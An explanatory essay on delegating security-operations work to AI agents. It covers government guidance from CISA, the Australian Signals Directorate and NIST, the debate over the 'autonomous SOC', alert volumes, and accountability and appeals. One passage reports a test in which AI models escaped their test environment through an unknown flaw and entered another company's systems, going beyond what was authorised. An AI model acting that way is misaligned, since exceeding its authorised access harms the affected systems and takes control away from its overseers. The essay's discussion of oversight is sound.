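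The joint guidance from the six agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is more cautious. It shares the matrix's main ideas, including gradual increases in autonomy and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Its examples of such actions include system resets and the deletion of important records. It also adds technical controls that the short SANS account leaves out. Each agent should have its own identity, hold powerful permissions only while it needs them, and be unable to alter logs. When unsure, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

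The agencies' weakest recommendation seems to be requiring several agents to agree on actions of moderate risk. This may add little if the agents share a model, because they would then share its mistakes.

The largest disagreement is over how far to delegate. SANS allows an agent to earn authority over consequential actions, whereas the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, that would exclude most work in a SOC, where even a triage agent reads employees' emails and login records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more permissive in a notice of 24 July, describing agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding. An organisation could reasonably treat the stricter wording as advice on where to start, but the agencies have not said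 how much evidence would justify expanding to riskier tasks.

NIST has not settled the matter either. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft on managing security risks that involve AI, including its use in defence. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft suggests that organisations define the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy while they respond to a risk. This is useful because staff need to know how to switch an agent off before an attack begins. NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft when it last updated its *Cyber AI Profile* page.

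A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to write that in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project includes separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but both were only proposals as of 20 October 2026. For now, an organisation that wants detailed American standards for delegating security decisions to agents has to work from drafts.

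### Can a SOC run without people?

Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* argues that vendors can't deliver the "autonomous SOC" they have promised for years. Its best evidence comes from scripted playbooks, which fit fewer situations with every step added. Forrester reports that security teams struggle to get much value from more than five to ten automated playbooks, most of which only gather information. A script can also do harm when one input is wrong, for instance by removing the chief executive's accounts because a personnel record wrongly lists the executive as having left. More broadly, Forrester argues that software stays within the purpose its designers gave it, while attackers look for whatever the designers overlooked.

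The article is undated and does not discuss LLMs, and part of its argument is now outdated. An agent like the one at the university chooses each lookup based on the result of the last, so it does not need a script that anticipates every case. Software has also become much better at finding what its designers overlooked. The July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards off, found an unknown software flaw, used it to escape their test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. This makes it hard to argue that machines lack the ingenuity for security work. But the models went beyond what anyone had authorised while pursuing the goal of their test, so the incident is also a strong reason to supervise such systems.

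The opposing argument is that people can't keep up with the number of alerts. Chen and colleagues write that large SOCs receive far more alerts than people can triage. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would occupy more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Li and colleagues' agent has processed 53,849 alerts, which would have taken analysts roughly 13,500 hours at fifteen minutes each. If software didn't decide what to do with these alerts, realistically nobody would look at most of them. A mediocre AI system could improve on that, even if a careful analyst would do better.

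A SOC may have too many alerts for people to read them all, but people still need to triage some of them for the automation to stay accurate. REFINE, for example, relies on analysts' recent verdicts and falls back on people when it finds no safe guidance. If analysts stopped triaging a type of alert, the system would have only its own decisions to relearn from and would gradually reinforce its own mistakes.

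Much of the dispute is about the word "autonomous". Some organisations are already close to autonomy if it means that software closes most alerts and performs some routine containment without asking. No published evidence shows a SOC working without people to supply local knowledge, check the results or decide how much risk the business will accept. Better models may reduce the need for people to supply knowledge and check results, since they can search for facts and test their own conclusions, but a company would still have to decide how many lost sales it would accept to prevent a theft.

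### Who answers for a delegated decision

When an analyst isolates the wrong server, it is clear who did it. An AI agent's mistake may have several causes, such as the vendor's model, an engineer's instructions, the limits a manager set and an analyst's hurried approval. In their opinion piece *When machines judge without knowing*, Patel and Weinbaum argue that responsibility becomes diffuse when organisations automate decisions without clear lines of accountability. Practitioners at the ISC2 workshop also found that organisations often assume who is accountable instead of stating it.

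Law firms and governments recommend naming someone to be accountable for an AI system's actions. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cybersecurity Insight*, conclude from NIST's draft that organisations should assign a human owner to those actions and define who approves the system's defensive measures. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* tells agencies to document accountability and escalation paths for autonomous decisions. Responsibility should rest mainly with whoever granted the system its authority and can withdraw it, because the analyst who approves each case can't change the limits, the workload or the model. The analyst should answer for checks they had the time and information to make.

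The owner also needs records that explain what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a chain of agents that approves a wrong payment, where each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented. They also note that an agent may act differently when given the same instructions twice. Investigators therefore can't rerun an agent to find out why it isolated a server. When an agent makes a decision, the organisation has to save the evidence the agent used, the model version, the limits in force and any human approval.

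The ISC2 workshop considered an AI system that wrongly locks an employee's account and tells the security team, and perhaps others, about suspicious activity under that person's name. Unlocking the account restores access but not necessarily the person's reputation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. These rules would very likely cover a dismissal that followed automatically from an AI verdict, but probably not an account lock that lasts an hour.

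An organisation can offer a simpler remedy for everyday mistakes. When the AI restricts an employee's access, a notice should tell them that software made the decision, what it restricted and how to reach someone who can reverse it. The employee has to be able to reach that person without email, including at night if the AI is allowed to act then. The notice need not reveal which signal triggered the restriction, since the reader may be an intruder. For the same reason, the reviewer should confirm the caller's identity through an independent channel before restoring access.

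The reviewer should then look for evidence the AI did not have, such as a travel booking that explains a foreign login, and should have the authority to overrule the AI. If the AI was wrong, the organisation should correct the incident record, tell everyone who received the original warning, and add the case to the tests for the next version of the system. However, appeals will mostly reveal false positives, because an intruder has no reason to appeal when the AI closes an alert about them.
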